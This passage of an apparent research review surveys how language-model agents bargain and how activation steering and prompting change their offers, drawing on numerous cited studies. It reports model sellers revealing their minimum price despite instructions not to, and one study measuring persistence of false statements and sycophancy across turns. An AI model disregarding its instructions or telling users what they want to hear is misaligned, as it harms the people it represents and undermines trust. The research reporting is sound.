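Kohler and Schlag also report that including guilt as well as envy improved the fit to the original data, but a version with only self-interest and envy made better forecasts. This bears on which trait to steer, because in people, envy (aversion to being behind) seems to be a more dependable part of fairness than guilt.

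In a two-round game, A's offers should rise and fall with the amount left after a refusal. Goeree and Holt (2000), in *Asymmetric Inequality Aversion and Noisy Behavior in Alternating-Offer Bargaining Games*, point out that concern for fairness and random choice both weaken this relationship, and they designed an experiment to separate the two. Strong activation steering can make a model's output erratic, so if a steered agent's offers barely respond to the amount left, its choices may have become more random rather than fairer.

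Whether people refuse an offer also depends on what refusing costs, which a fixed $30 rule cannot capture. Zwick and Mak describe an experiment by Zwick and Chen in which each refusal cost one player much more than the other. The weaker player was more likely to make a disadvantageous counter-offer when the stronger player's cost of delay was higher, and less likely when their own was higher. An agent with a humanlike dislike of unfairness would have a different threshold in each game.

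Strategic play can also replace habits. In another experiment that Zwick and Mak describe, people first played against robots programmed to settle on a particular outcome, such as an equal split. When they later played each other, they began as the robots had conditioned them to and gradually moved to an equilibrium of the game. Unlike masking, this is a real loss of the habit, and it happened because people adapted to the game.

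### When the counterpart doesn't know

In an experiment, A usually doesn't know that B has been steered, so in an ultimatum game A's offer depends only on what A believes about responders in general. Steering B to refuse less than $30 cannot raise that offer and can only lead B to refuse a low offer and get nothing. In a longer game, B's refusals and counter-offers give A a chance to learn that B won't accept less than $30.

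Learning the other side's preferences takes time, and delay costs money. Kohler (2012), in *Incomplete Information about Social Preferences Explains Equal Division and Delay in Bargaining*, analysed a three-round game in which one side might be selfish or envious and only that side knew which. This uncertainty can explain why agreements are delayed and why a player in a strong position doesn't use its full advantage.

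In case 2, an A who doesn't know about the steering offers B the usual $47.40. If B bargains as though A knew, B refuses and offers A $31. A takes B for an ordinary bargainer and refuses too. Suppose A eventually realises how patient B is, and they settle on the split from case 2. The money still shrinks by 10% a round, however patient steering has made B. B does better than the original $47.40 if they settle by round four, when B's share is worth about $50 in round-one money. If they settle in round five, it is worth only $43.

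A slight suspicion that B is very patient cannot help B, but a slight suspicion that B is impatient can hurt it, according to a result by Joel Watson that Mauleon and Vannetelbosch cite.

Steering toward fairness could shorten the search for a deal. In Mauleon and Vannetelbosch's model, with each side's annual discount rate between 4% and 32%, the longest possible delay falls from 50 days to 32 as one player's concern about inequality rises from weak to strong. That player becomes more willing to concede, and the other, selfish player has less to gain by holding out. These are upper limits, so actual delays could be much shorter. Leroch (2015), in *Rubinstein Bargaining with Other-Regarding Preferences*, finds that players who dislike each other's gains take longer to agree and reach less equal deals. Because delay reduces the money left to divide, a steered trait can change the total as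 well as each side's share.

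## How do language-model agents bargain when nobody steers them?

Unsteered language models don't bargain like the selfish, perfectly rational players assumed in the last section. Recent models nearly always reach a deal when one is possible, but how they divide the surplus varies with the model, the prompt and what each side knows. In several experiments, the opening price strongly predicts the final one. Some sellers settle for the lowest price they are allowed to accept, while agents that know each other's limits tend to split the surplus about evenly. These tendencies are the baseline for judging any effect of steering.

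### Turning a negotiation into software

An experimenter has to decide which agent makes the first offer, how long the game lasts, how much the agents lose by delaying, and what counts as acceptance. Some of these choices affect how long a steered trait can appear to last.

In *GLEE*, Alice always makes the first offer, and the game runs for either 12 rounds or a large number that neither agent knows. The prompt describes discounting as inflation. In most of the other experiments here, waiting until the deadline doesn't reduce an agent's payoff. Those experiments can show that an agent steered toward patience bargains for longer, but not that it would accept a smaller payoff in order to wait.

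In *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025), the seller always made the first offer. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had each side open half of the games, which separates the advantage of going first from that of being the seller. It also let each side move its price only toward the other's. A buyer that has bid $60 under this rule can't go back to $50, so a single generous opening bid would prevent it from bidding lower for the rest of the game, even if the steering had worn off completely.

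Agents in *GLEE* respond to an offer with a separate reply, "accept" or "reject". In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), each message instead contained an offer and a true-or-false field for whether the model believed the two sides had reached an acceptable deal. In Cosentino and colleagues' study, agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale and could leave out any term they didn't want to change. The software filled in missing terms from the other side's last offer, so an agent that didn't mention the warranty in effect accepted the other side's position on it.

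The car-sale prompt also changed during the negotiation. Its instructions were to explore at first, to "converge toward a deal" from turn 16, and, from turn 31, to accept any offer better than the agent's walk-away point. Late concessions in that game may therefore come from the instructions, regardless of the trait an agent began with.

### Rubinstein's game, played by models

The bargaining games in *GLEE* are the closest of these to Rubinstein's model. Shapira and colleagues created 384 versions by varying each side's discount factor (0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 1), the sum (from $100 to $1 million), the length of the game, whether agents knew each other's discount factors, and whether they could attach messages to their offers. Thirteen models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, played about 33,700 games.

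Efficiency in these games is the value of both payoffs after any delay, as a fraction of the original sum. If p is Alice's share, fairness is

1 − 4(p − ½)²

In the transcript described earlier, Alice's demand for $900 out of $1,000 would have scored 0.36 for fairness, and the even split Alice accepted scored 1. That split scored 0.95 for efficiency because the delay had cost Bob $50. A game without agreement scores 0 for efficiency but 1 for fairness, so average fairness can rise because more negotiations fail.

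Changing the rules had modest effects. Long games of unknown length were three to four percentage points more efficient than 12-round games, and allowing messages improved both efficiency and fairness by a point or two. Fairness fell by about three to four points when agents knew each other's discount factors, possibly because they took some advantage of a counterpart who lost more by waiting. That drop is small given that, in theory, patience alone can give one side everything.

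Shapira and colleagues also recruited people online to play against one of the models, Gemini 1.5 Flash. As openers, people earned more than any model did in that role, and as responders they earned far less. The correlation between the opener's first offer and final payoff was 0.63 when the model opened against a person and 0.18 when a person opened against the model. Shapira and colleagues conclude that first offers anchor people more than they anchor models, meaning that people's later judgements are pulled closer to the first offer. A simpler explanation is that people may have accepted sooner, since the opener's payoff equals the first offer whenever the responder accepts it.

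### A house sale with $10,000 to divide

Shah and colleagues compared models with people in a setting from an earlier human experiment. The seller of a house would take $225,000 or more, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Both knew the asking price was $240,000, but neither knew the other's limit. Each of four small OpenAI models played both sides in 100 negotiations, some in free text and some with numbers only.

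To describe the timing of concessions, they fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

y = d + b tanh(ax − c)

Here y is the offer on turn x. The offers centre on d and move a total distance of 2b, a sets how abruptly they move, and c sets when. *Burstiness* is the product of a and b after rescaling, so it is high when an agent makes a large concession quickly. The rigidity index is

1 − 1.32 / (|a|T)

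where T is the number of turns and 1.32/|a| is roughly how many of them the fast part of the curve takes up. The index is near 1 when an agent concedes in one short burst and near 0 when it moves steadily throughout. Human buyers scored 0.64 in negotiations that averaged 5.6 turns, so they made most of their movement within about two turns.

| | Median price, free text | Median price, numbers only | Buyer's rigidity, free text | Seller's rigidity, free text |
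|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0.008 | 0.58 |

People settled at the midpoint, but two of the models usually settled at the seller's minimum, which left the seller with no gain. Sellers often revealed that minimum early, despite instructions not to.

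The rigidity index measures the timing of an agent's concessions and ignores their size. An agent whose offers barely change can therefore score low, because there is no burst of concessions to detect. Shah and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1-mini's score of 0.008 as a buyer shows over-compliance, but its offers centred on $225,000 and it bought at that price, so it can hardly have conceded much. Steering could make an agent much more generous without changing its score, and could also change the score without affecting the price.

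The models' tendency toward $225,000 may also come from the prompt. Shah and colleagues printed buyer prompts for versions of the game in which one side had more bargaining power. These prompts give the buyer a "target price" of $225,000, so a buyer that sticks to this figure is following its instructions. The buyer's target doesn't explain why sellers gave in, since their prompts named $240,000 as the asking price.

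Those versions also show that a baseline can depend heavily on the prompt. In one version, where the seller urgently needed to sell, o4-mini's median price was $235,000 when the prompt included a description of the house and recent prices nearby, and $225,000 when it didn't. The whole surplus moved from the seller to the buyer, although neither side's limit had changed. Measuring the effect of steering therefore requires an unsteered comparison under the same prompt. The baseline must also leave room for the price to change, because a seller that already settles at its minimum can't show the effect of more generosity.

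### How much of the result is in the opening price?

Ríos and colleagues reran three games from NegotiationArena, a platform that Federico Bianchi and colleagues introduced in 2024. The original experiments found strong anchoring in earlier models. The rerun used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

In the anchoring test, two copies of the same model negotiated a sale 100 times. The seller's cost was drawn at random between 20 and 40, and the buyer's limit between 60 and 80. Ríos and colleagues expressed the opening and final prices as positions between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit. The rank correlation between the opening and final positions was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

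Some of that correlation could come from measuring prices relative to the limits. Suppose a seller always opened at 50 and always settled at 48. With limits of 20 and 60, those prices are 75% and 70% of the way from the seller's limit to the buyer's. With limits of 40 and 80, they are 25% and 20%. The two positions move together even though neither price has changed. This is plausible because the models' opening prices did cluster at 50 and other multiples of five, whatever the seller's cost.

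The car sales are better evidence. Across 123 agreements for a sedan, Cosentino and colleagues found that the first price proposed strongly predicted the final price, while how much either side cared about price predicted it only weakly. These were ordinary prices, and the permitted price ranges were the same each time, so the problem above doesn't arise. The opening price also seems unlikely to have been merely a sign of how much the agents cared about money.

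Even so, nobody assigned the opening prices at random. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. In it, GPT and Gemini models bargained over a camera initially priced at either $550 or $520. The paper also varied who made the first offer, and average prices were lower when the buyer did. Some buyers made what the paper calls reversed concessions, offers that moved away from a settlement. An experiment on steering would need to repeat each game many times to distinguish these reversals from a steered trait wearing off.

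If opening offers anchor later ones, steering an agent only on its first turn could change the final agreement. However, round-number openings could hide a weak effect. A seller steered slightly toward greed might still open at 50, while slightly stronger steering might move its opening to 55.

### The counterpart matters too

In another set of sales, the seller's cost was 40 and the buyer's limit was 60, and each model played 120 games in each role. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to earn more than its opponents both as buyer and as seller. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was a strong seller but a weak buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles.

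Which role did better also depended on the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits. When two copies of Claude 4.5 Sonnet played each other, sellers did better until the gap reached about 50, and buyers did better beyond that. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the change came at about 65. This reversal alone could make steering appear to favour sellers when the gap was small and buyers when it was large.

Ríos and colleagues also ran NegotiationArena's "multi-turn ultimatum" game, in which, despite the name, a refusal ends the game only if it comes at the last offer. As proposer against GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of 83.35, far above an equal share. It also did best as the first player in the resource-exchange game, where agents swap two kinds of item. The score there is the net change in the number of items an agent holds, so one side's gain is always the other's loss. The score can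 therefore show only that one model dominates another, not whether they found a trade that suited both.

Which model bargains best depends on its counterpart. In *GLEE*, the most successful responder was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the opener that earned the most against it was Mistral Large, which ranked eleventh of the thirteen openers overall. If a steered agent and its unsteered comparison face different counterparts, a difference in their results may have little to do with steering.

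### Knowing what the other side wants

A good negotiator gives up things that matter more to the other side and asks for something valuable in return. To test whether agents do this, Cosentino and colleagues gave one side, both or neither a ranked list of the other's preferences. They ran 100 car sales in each condition with Qwen3-235B and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. Their utility scale runs from 0, where an agent would walk away, to 1, its ideal deal.

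When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average utility rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The buyer's gain is well outside the margin of error and was almost the same with DeepSeek-R1. The seller's loss is less certain, but there is no sign that the information helped the seller.

The informed agents had understood what they were told about the other side. Cosentino and colleagues extracted beliefs from the models' written reasoning and checked whether they named one of the other side's five most important terms and the right direction. Informed agents were right about 70% of the time by the middle of the negotiation. Before any offer, one buyer noted that the seller cared little about the trade-in value or the down payment, so it could push on those terms.

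When an agent moved toward what it believed the other side wanted, it typically gained nothing on its own priorities in the same offer. In disputes over the model, interior, warranty or service package, buyers got their preferred option 63% to 91% of the time. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior didn't get a noticeably higher price; the difference was under $1,000.

The prompt told every agent that making a deal was important, which encourages concessions, but it also told informed agents never to give away what the other side valued without getting something in return. The rule that filled in missing terms may have added to the sellers' losses, because it treated silence as agreement. Still, the experiment shows that a model can describe a strategy in its reasoning without carrying it out in its offers.

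### Giving in and splitting evenly

*Early capitulation* means accepting a poor offer when holding out would probably bring a better one. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes something like it in a game with several players, where language models negotiated conservatively and accepted most offers. But the supply-chain agents in Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. Whether unsteered agents give in early seems to depend on the game, so a quick agreement alone is weak evidence that steering toward generosity worked.

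The evidence for even splits is strongest when both sides know how much there is to divide. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on sales of cheap goods such as rice and soap. When buyer and seller knew each other's limits, the buyer got between 50% and 56% of the surplus on average. Both sides name a price at the same time in each of up to six rounds and trade at the midpoint once the bid reaches the asking price, so these games are not quite alternating offers.

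When one side's limit was hidden, the split was no longer even. The agent that didn't know the other's limit got more than half, although theory predicts that the better-informed side should do better. Uninformed buyers got 58% to 70%, and uninformed sellers got 62% to 68%. In about two-thirds of games, the uninformed agent opened with a price beyond the other's limit, whereas informed agents opened more softly and conceded more. The even split under full information therefore doesn't reflect a fixed preference for equality, which would have led informed agents to insist on half.

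In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents with different projects divided shared resources, and both asked for the same amount of a resource in 12.5% of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this most often and GPT-5 Mini least. Almost half of these equal splits came with a worse outcome than the agents could have reached, because their projects needed different things. Agents can thus split equally to avoid working out a better deal, without any concern for the other side.

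*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen comparisons of models with people and concludes that models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium. In bargaining, being fairer and being closer to equilibrium are different tendencies, because the equilibrium of an ultimatum game is far from an equal split. If an agent already offers half, a fairness vector has little room to show an effect, so steering the agent toward selfishness might reveal more.

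### What changes with newer models

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in price negotiations of up to ten rounds. Every model faced the same simulated counterpart, which set its prices by fixed rules. GPT-4o-mini, one of the four models in the house-sale study, reached a deal in only about half of the games where one was possible. It captured 19% of the surplus, while a simple program that moved 1% of the way to its limit with each offer captured 27%. The other twelve models reached a deal at least 93% of the time and captured between 52% and 69%, so the weak sellers in the house-sale study are a poor guide to recent models.

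Newer models may also make better use of what they know. When Zhang and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.7 the counterpart's actual limit, urgency and attitude, it did at least as well as the optimal strategy they had calculated. Giving it only the correct probabilities barely helped. The Qwen and DeepSeek agents in the car sale had ranked preferences and still failed to benefit, but they were negotiating ten terms, while the agents in Zhang and colleagues' study negotiated only a price.

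Each model had a recognisable bargaining style, such as opening high and holding firm or settling quickly. Style varied much less between types of counterpart than between models. This stability makes the effects of steering easier to detect. However, the same steering vector at the same strength could look effective in one model and useless in another that already bargained in the intended way.

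The wording of messages affected the result even though it carried no binding offer. The counterpart's messages revealed its attitude in some games and were neutral in others, while the rules for setting its prices stayed the same. All 13 models captured less of the surplus, by 1 to 6 percentage points, when the messages revealed attitude. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to agents conceding too much to a warm counterpart and coping badly with a pushy one. The loss was smaller in games about real products with known price histories. Steering that changes an agent's tone but not its offers could therefore still change the deal, because the counterpart reacts to the tone.

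## What has steering done in one-shot bargaining games?

In experiments where a model makes a single decision and counter-offers aren't allowed, steering can change how much the model offers and which offers it accepts. One altruism vector raised a model's average gift from $15 to $55 out of $100. Steering away from generosity worked in one model but mostly failed in another. Steering toward altruism seems to make some responders accept smaller offers and others demand larger ones, and one vector made a model sound more forgiving but act less forgiving.

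### Larger gifts and larger offers

The simplest test of generosity is the dictator game, in which one party divides a sum and the other has no say. Sun and Zhang used this game to test the altruism vector they had built from answers to moral dilemmas. They added the vector at layer 20 of Qwen 2.5-7B's 28 layers. Without steering, the model gave away $15 of its $100 on average. With steering at α = 3, it gave away $55. Its offers in the ultimatum game also rose.

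Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, derived their steering vector from the dictator game itself. (A different team built the price-negotiation benchmark in the last section.) They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct two prompts that differed in one word, making it either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. They compared the resulting activations using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Each feature has a fixed direction and often corresponds to a recognisable idea.

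They kept features that differed consistently across nine versions of the prompt pair, with different sums, synonyms and phrasing. At each layer, the steering vector is

f = Σ Δfᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and Δfᵢ is how much more active that feature was under the generous prompt. The final vector used 655 features.

Under a neutral prompt, adding this vector (α = 1) raised dictator gifts and ultimatum offers, and subtracting it (α = −1) lowered them. The vector had the same effect in the trust game, where an investor sends part of an endowment to another player, who receives triple that amount and may return some of it. The model sent 16.4% of its endowment without steering, 43.2% with the vector added, and 2.8% with it subtracted.

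Zhang and colleagues calculated gift sizes from the model's token probabilities instead of sampling answers. They took the ten most likely next tokens, kept the valid amounts, and averaged them, weighted by probability. This detects small shifts, but the average can move while the model's most likely answer stays the same.

### Altruism, a sharing norm, or just a different number?

The altruistic opener from the earlier calculations valued the other side's dollar at 20 cents, so in a dictator game they would give nothing. An opener who valued the other side's dollar above their own would give everything. An average gift of $55 fits neither case, unless the model was switching between giving nothing and giving everything. A norm of sharing about equally fits better. The words that Zhang and colleagues' features made more likely included "zero" and "minimal" for the self-interested features,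 and "split", "equal" and "50" for the fair features.

As a placebo test, Zhang and colleagues applied the vector to three trick questions to check whether it shifts numerical answers in general. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball, so the ball costs $1, not the tempting $2. Steering barely changed the answers. This evidence is useful but limited, because steering may have less effect on questions with a right answer than on open choices. The vector also raised contributions to a shared pot when the model had only $20 to give, so it can't simply be pushing answers toward 50.

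In the ultimatum game, unlike the dictator game, a proposer may also offer more because it expects a low offer to be rejected, as human proposers seem to. Sun and Zhang built separate vectors for what the model expects of others, and these changed its predictions about other agents more than the original altruism and forgiveness vectors did. This suggests that the model's own behaviour and its expectations of others are partly separate, so an experimenter could try to raise the opening offer by steering either one. In a longer game, the two kinds of steering might have different effects after the first refusal, because a refusal gives the proposer new information about the other side but no new reason to be kind.

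### Steering away from generosity

Sun and Zhang had much less success steering in the negative direction. The model became slightly more self-interested down to α = −2, but below that its dictator gifts and ultimatum offers went back up. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, gifts fell steadily as α became more negative.

The models' different starting points may be part of the explanation. Qwen gave away little by default, and its answers were much the same when it was told to be self-interested. Llama's default was closer to its generous behaviour. It gave 46.4% with no persona, 49.1% when told to be generous and 22.1% when told to be selfish. Most of the contrast behind Llama's "generosity" vector is therefore between selfish and ordinary behaviour, while Qwen's is between ordinary and altruistic behaviour.

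A lack of room to fall can't fully explain the result, though. Llama's unsteered investment in the trust game, 16.4%, was about as low as Qwen's dictator gift, and negative steering still removed most of it. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may lie along a different direction from altruism, in which case subtracting altruism would not produce selfishness. The rise below −2 might also come from damaged output, since the text becomes less coherent at strong settings. Either way, an experimenter who wants a tougher negotiator would do better to build a vector from examples of tough bargaining than to reverse the sign of a generous one.

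### Which offers do steered responders accept?

Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the responder. They offered it different amounts out of 100 tokens and recorded how many of 40 copies accepted each offer. This gives an acceptance curve, and the threshold is the offer at which the curve rises.

| Intervention | Approximate threshold |
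|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Prompt describing an altruistic person | 10 or lower |
| Six worked examples, all refusing | 40 |
| Six worked examples, all accepting | 10 |
| Steering with a probe, across settings | 30 to 60 |

Mixing refusals and acceptances among the worked examples gave intermediate thresholds. Prompting was therefore a serious alternative to activation steering here. It was much less useful in a lottery task, where describing the agent as "barely" risk-taking had no effect and describing it as "slightly" risk-taking made it gamble for very small rewards. Boosting sparse-autoencoder features changed behavior more gradually.

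A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Fan and colleagues trained one to distinguish accepted offers, which they labelled high altruism, from refused offers, which they labelled low. They then steered by adding the probe's learned direction to the activations. But the size of an offer largely determines whether the model accepts it, so the direction may represent how good the offer is as much as how generous the responder is. The probe's scores also rose on average as steering made agents refuse more, when a measure of altruism should have fallen.

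A low threshold doesn't necessarily show altruism. The selfish responder of game theory also accepts 10 tokens, so an ultimatum game can't be used to distinguish the two. A longer game could be, because a selfish responder would refuse 10 tokens if a counter-offer could bring in more, while one that cared about the proposer would have less reason to refuse.

Zhang and colleagues asked their responder to name the lowest offer it would take. Positive steering apparently raised this minimum, as it raised offers. So a vector for generosity made the responder more demanding, whereas Fan and colleagues' altruistic persona made it accept almost anything. Both behaviors fit a reasonable meaning of "prosocial", the first closer to fairness and the second to self-sacrifice. In alternating offers, a fairness-minded agent would hold out for an equal split, while a self-sacrificing one would give in.

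### Steering emotions

In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) steered six models toward anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness. They trained a small set of extra weights in each model's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. The weights stay fixed after training, but unlike adding a fixed vector, their effect on the activations depends on the text the model is processing.

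Each model played the dictator, the ultimatum proposer and the ultimatum responder. Jafari and colleagues ran each combination of emotion and role 200 times and checked whether behaviour changed in the same direction as in people. A match scored two points, an ambiguous change one and a mismatch none, for a maximum of 30 across the 15 combinations.

The six models scored between 15 and 22, and five of them scored higher than a comparison condition that supplied the emotion through the prompt. Changes in random directions would score 15 on average, and would reach 22 or more about 6% of the time if no result were ambiguous. The average across models was 17.8 with *MetaSteer* and 15.2 in the comparison condition, so emotion prompting did about as well as chance at reproducing the human pattern. The score also ignores the size of a change, so a $1 change in an angry proposer's offer counts as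 much as a $30 change.

### Forgiving words, less forgiving choices

In the dictator game, Sun and Zhang's altruism vector changed both the wording of the answers and the amount of money given. The word "utility" appeared an average of 1.5 times per answer at α = −3 and almost never at α = 3, while "kind" went from never to about once per answer.

In one test of their forgiveness vector, the model had to decide how much to send in a trust game to a partner who had previously returned nothing. With stronger steering, the model sent less money, even though another model rated its answers as more forgiving. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence through a small, careful first step, and sent around $30. The unsteered model was more likely to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and dwell on what the investment might earn.

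The steered model's choices also became less forgiving in two other settings. In one, the model could pay $5 to make an agent that had taken too much lose $15. In the other, it chose between partners with good and bad records. The vector evidently captured a way of talking about forgiveness, which includes talk of caution and earning back trust. A negotiator steered this way might reply to an insulting offer without resentment but concede less than it otherwise would.

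GPT-4.1-mini both rated the traits and extracted the decisions, and Sun and Zhang acknowledge that this could introduce shared biases. The dollar amounts are still the safer measure, since extracting them requires less judgement than rating forgiveness. Zhang and colleagues avoided the issue by asking only for an integer, but their results can't show whether the model's wording would have changed too.

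### Changing how an agent responds to threats

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to change a more specific behavior, how an agent responds to threats. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a person gives an agent so that others will threaten something harmless instead of something the person cares about. For example, an agent could be made to mind a rival burning $100 of its own money as much as the rival spending $100 on hostile advertising. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, and carrying out that threat hurts only the rival.

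For a surrogate goal to work, the agent has to give in to surrogate threats and ordinary threats equally often. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios with both kinds of threat and sampled 20 responses to each. They compared a prompt explaining the goal, fine-tuning (further training on example responses), and a three-step procedure. In that procedure, the model detects a surrogate threat, rewrites it as an ordinary one, and responds to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation. Surrogate goals can't influence the decision because the last step doesn't mention them.

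Fine-tuning matched the two responses best, the three-step procedure did nearly as well, and the prompt did much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed behaviour by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The figure for the prompt was a little over 5% when the model reasoned before answering and more than 10% when it didn't.

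This ranking is for making two responses match, which is a different task from making an agent more generous. The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, and newer models may follow a complicated prompt better. Even strong unsteered models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so they needed correcting before the test could begin.

### Would current models respond in the same way?

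All the activation-steering results above come from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the *MetaSteer* models were no larger than 9 billion. The way these models bargain before steering may be unusual. Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, studied Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in a game where a seller can spend $8,000 adapting a product to one buyer, who then makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Newly started buyer agents offered at most $1,000 for an adapted product worth $22,000 to them. All 768 sellers tested accepted a low offer, either a token amount or half of what they had already spent.

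Removing the instruction to maximise profit made almost no difference. The business setting is quite unlike a request to divide $100, so the comparison with Llama's 46.4% gift is loose. Still, when a buyer already offers next to nothing, a selfishness vector can barely lower the offer but a generosity vector can raise it a great deal, which is the reverse of Llama's position in the dictator game.

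### What a single decision leaves out

Sun and Zhang write that "All games are one-shot and anonymous", which is the main limit of their work. When they or Zhang and colleagues raised a proposer's offer, no counterpart replied, so the experiments measured offers but not agreements. Fan and colleagues measured acceptance, but their offers came from a fixed list, and they leave interacting agents to future work. Oesterheld and colleagues only let their agents give in or refuse. They name multi-step decisions as an extension, and point out that if an agent could also fight back, for example with its own advertising, it would be unclear what the matching response to burning money should be.

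The game also ends when the responder refuses in these designs. Suppose steering raises a responder's acceptance threshold from 30 tokens to 60 and the offer is 50. In alternating offers, the responder would refuse and then make a counteroffer. It might ask for 60 tokens or 90, and we can't predict which from its threshold alone.

Some of Sun and Zhang's forgiveness tests included a history, such as a partner who had cheated in the previous round, but the experimenters wrote that history. The steered model never had to respond to a counterpart's reaction to its own earlier words and offers.

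Even without steering, a short history that a model has actually taken part in can affect its offers. Yao and colleagues asked some Claude buyers for an offer after they and the seller had exchanged decisions about whether to take part. With no contract in place, 11 of 64 offered at least the full cost of adapting the product. Fresh copies that were told of the same events never offered more than a token amount. GPT-6.1 Sol buyers made token offers in both cases.

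## Why might a steering effect fade or last as messages accumulate?

As a negotiation gets longer, an instruction to be generous makes up less of the text the agent's model processes, and the counterpart's demands make up more. The agent's own generous messages also accumulate and may keep it generous. Experiments show that instructions lose influence over long conversations and that earlier answers affect later ones. The reason instructions lose influence is less certain, and applying any of these findings to offers of money is mostly conjecture.

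### Instructions lose ground

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts. One might have to reply in French, for example, and the other to sound joyful. To test the French speaker in any round, the researchers replaced its partner's message with a standard question, and a program scored how French the reply was. Across 200 conversations between copies of Llama 2 70B, such scores fell substantially within eight rounds. The tested copy also began to follow its partner's instruction, which was not in its own prompt.

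Li and colleagues propose attention decay as the explanation. When a language model generates a token, its attention mechanism gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the system prompt's share of this weight stayed roughly level while the chatbot wrote a message, then dropped sharply after its partner had spoken. Dilution by added tokens can't fully explain this, because it would also have lowered the share as the chatbot's own message got longer.

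These measurements show only that attention to the system prompt and obedience to it fall together. A method called split-softmax tests more directly whether the loss of attention causes the loss of obedience. It raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1, so at k = 0.5 a share of 10% becomes 32%. This reduced the drift, which suggests that attention affects how long an instruction keeps its effect. But extra attention might help even if something else caused the drift. Repeating the system prompt during the conversation also reduced the drift, and worked better than split-softmax in the later rounds.

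### A vector does not recede, but it can build up

A steering vector added at every token takes up no space in the conversation, so later messages can't crowd it out. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a constant vector shifted a Llama model's activations by a steady amount across turns. Behaviour can still change because the conversation also affects the activations.

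Once the experimenter stops adding the vector, little of its effect may survive inside the network. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested this on simple word tasks by adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one, which left intact any changes the layers in between had made. In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector removed the effect unless the subtraction came late in the network, at about layer 18 or beyond in Llama and layer 22 or beyond in Qwen. The layers in between had not quickly produced changes that could sustain the effect without the vector.

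One-time steering would then reach later turns mainly through what the agent has written. It could also reach them through a cache, where software often stores the representations of earlier tokens to avoid processing the whole transcript again. Tokens written under steering leave altered entries in this cache. If steering continues, later tokens draw on those entries while also receiving the steering vector themselves, so the effect can build up. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* gives this accumulation as a reason activation steering can overshoot. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), a common vector method fell into repetition loops over 20 turns with a persistent cache. A test of whether one-time steering lasts through the agent's words should therefore clear the cache when steering stops.

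### When behaviour repeats itself

An agent's own messages can keep it generous only if models tend to repeat what they have already done. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured this repetition in 20-turn conversations for refusals, false statements and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They added the probability that a behaviour continues after an answer that shows it to the probability that it stays absent after an answer that doesn't. The sum would be 1 if the previous answer made no difference, and it averaged 1.31. On one set of harmful requests, three open models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after any other answer.

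Part of that gap may arise because Simhi and colleagues put similar questions next to each other. A model would probably refuse two similar requests even if it had no record of the first. The effect weakened when they shuffled the topics, which fits both explanations.

Even if we take this result at face value, this kind of repetition fades. If each answer depends only on the previous one, the fraction of an effect that survives each further answer is the sum minus 1. The sum for those harmful requests was 1.57, so 57% of the effect of one forced refusal would remain after one more answer, 32% after two and 19% after three.

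### Steering and context in one equation

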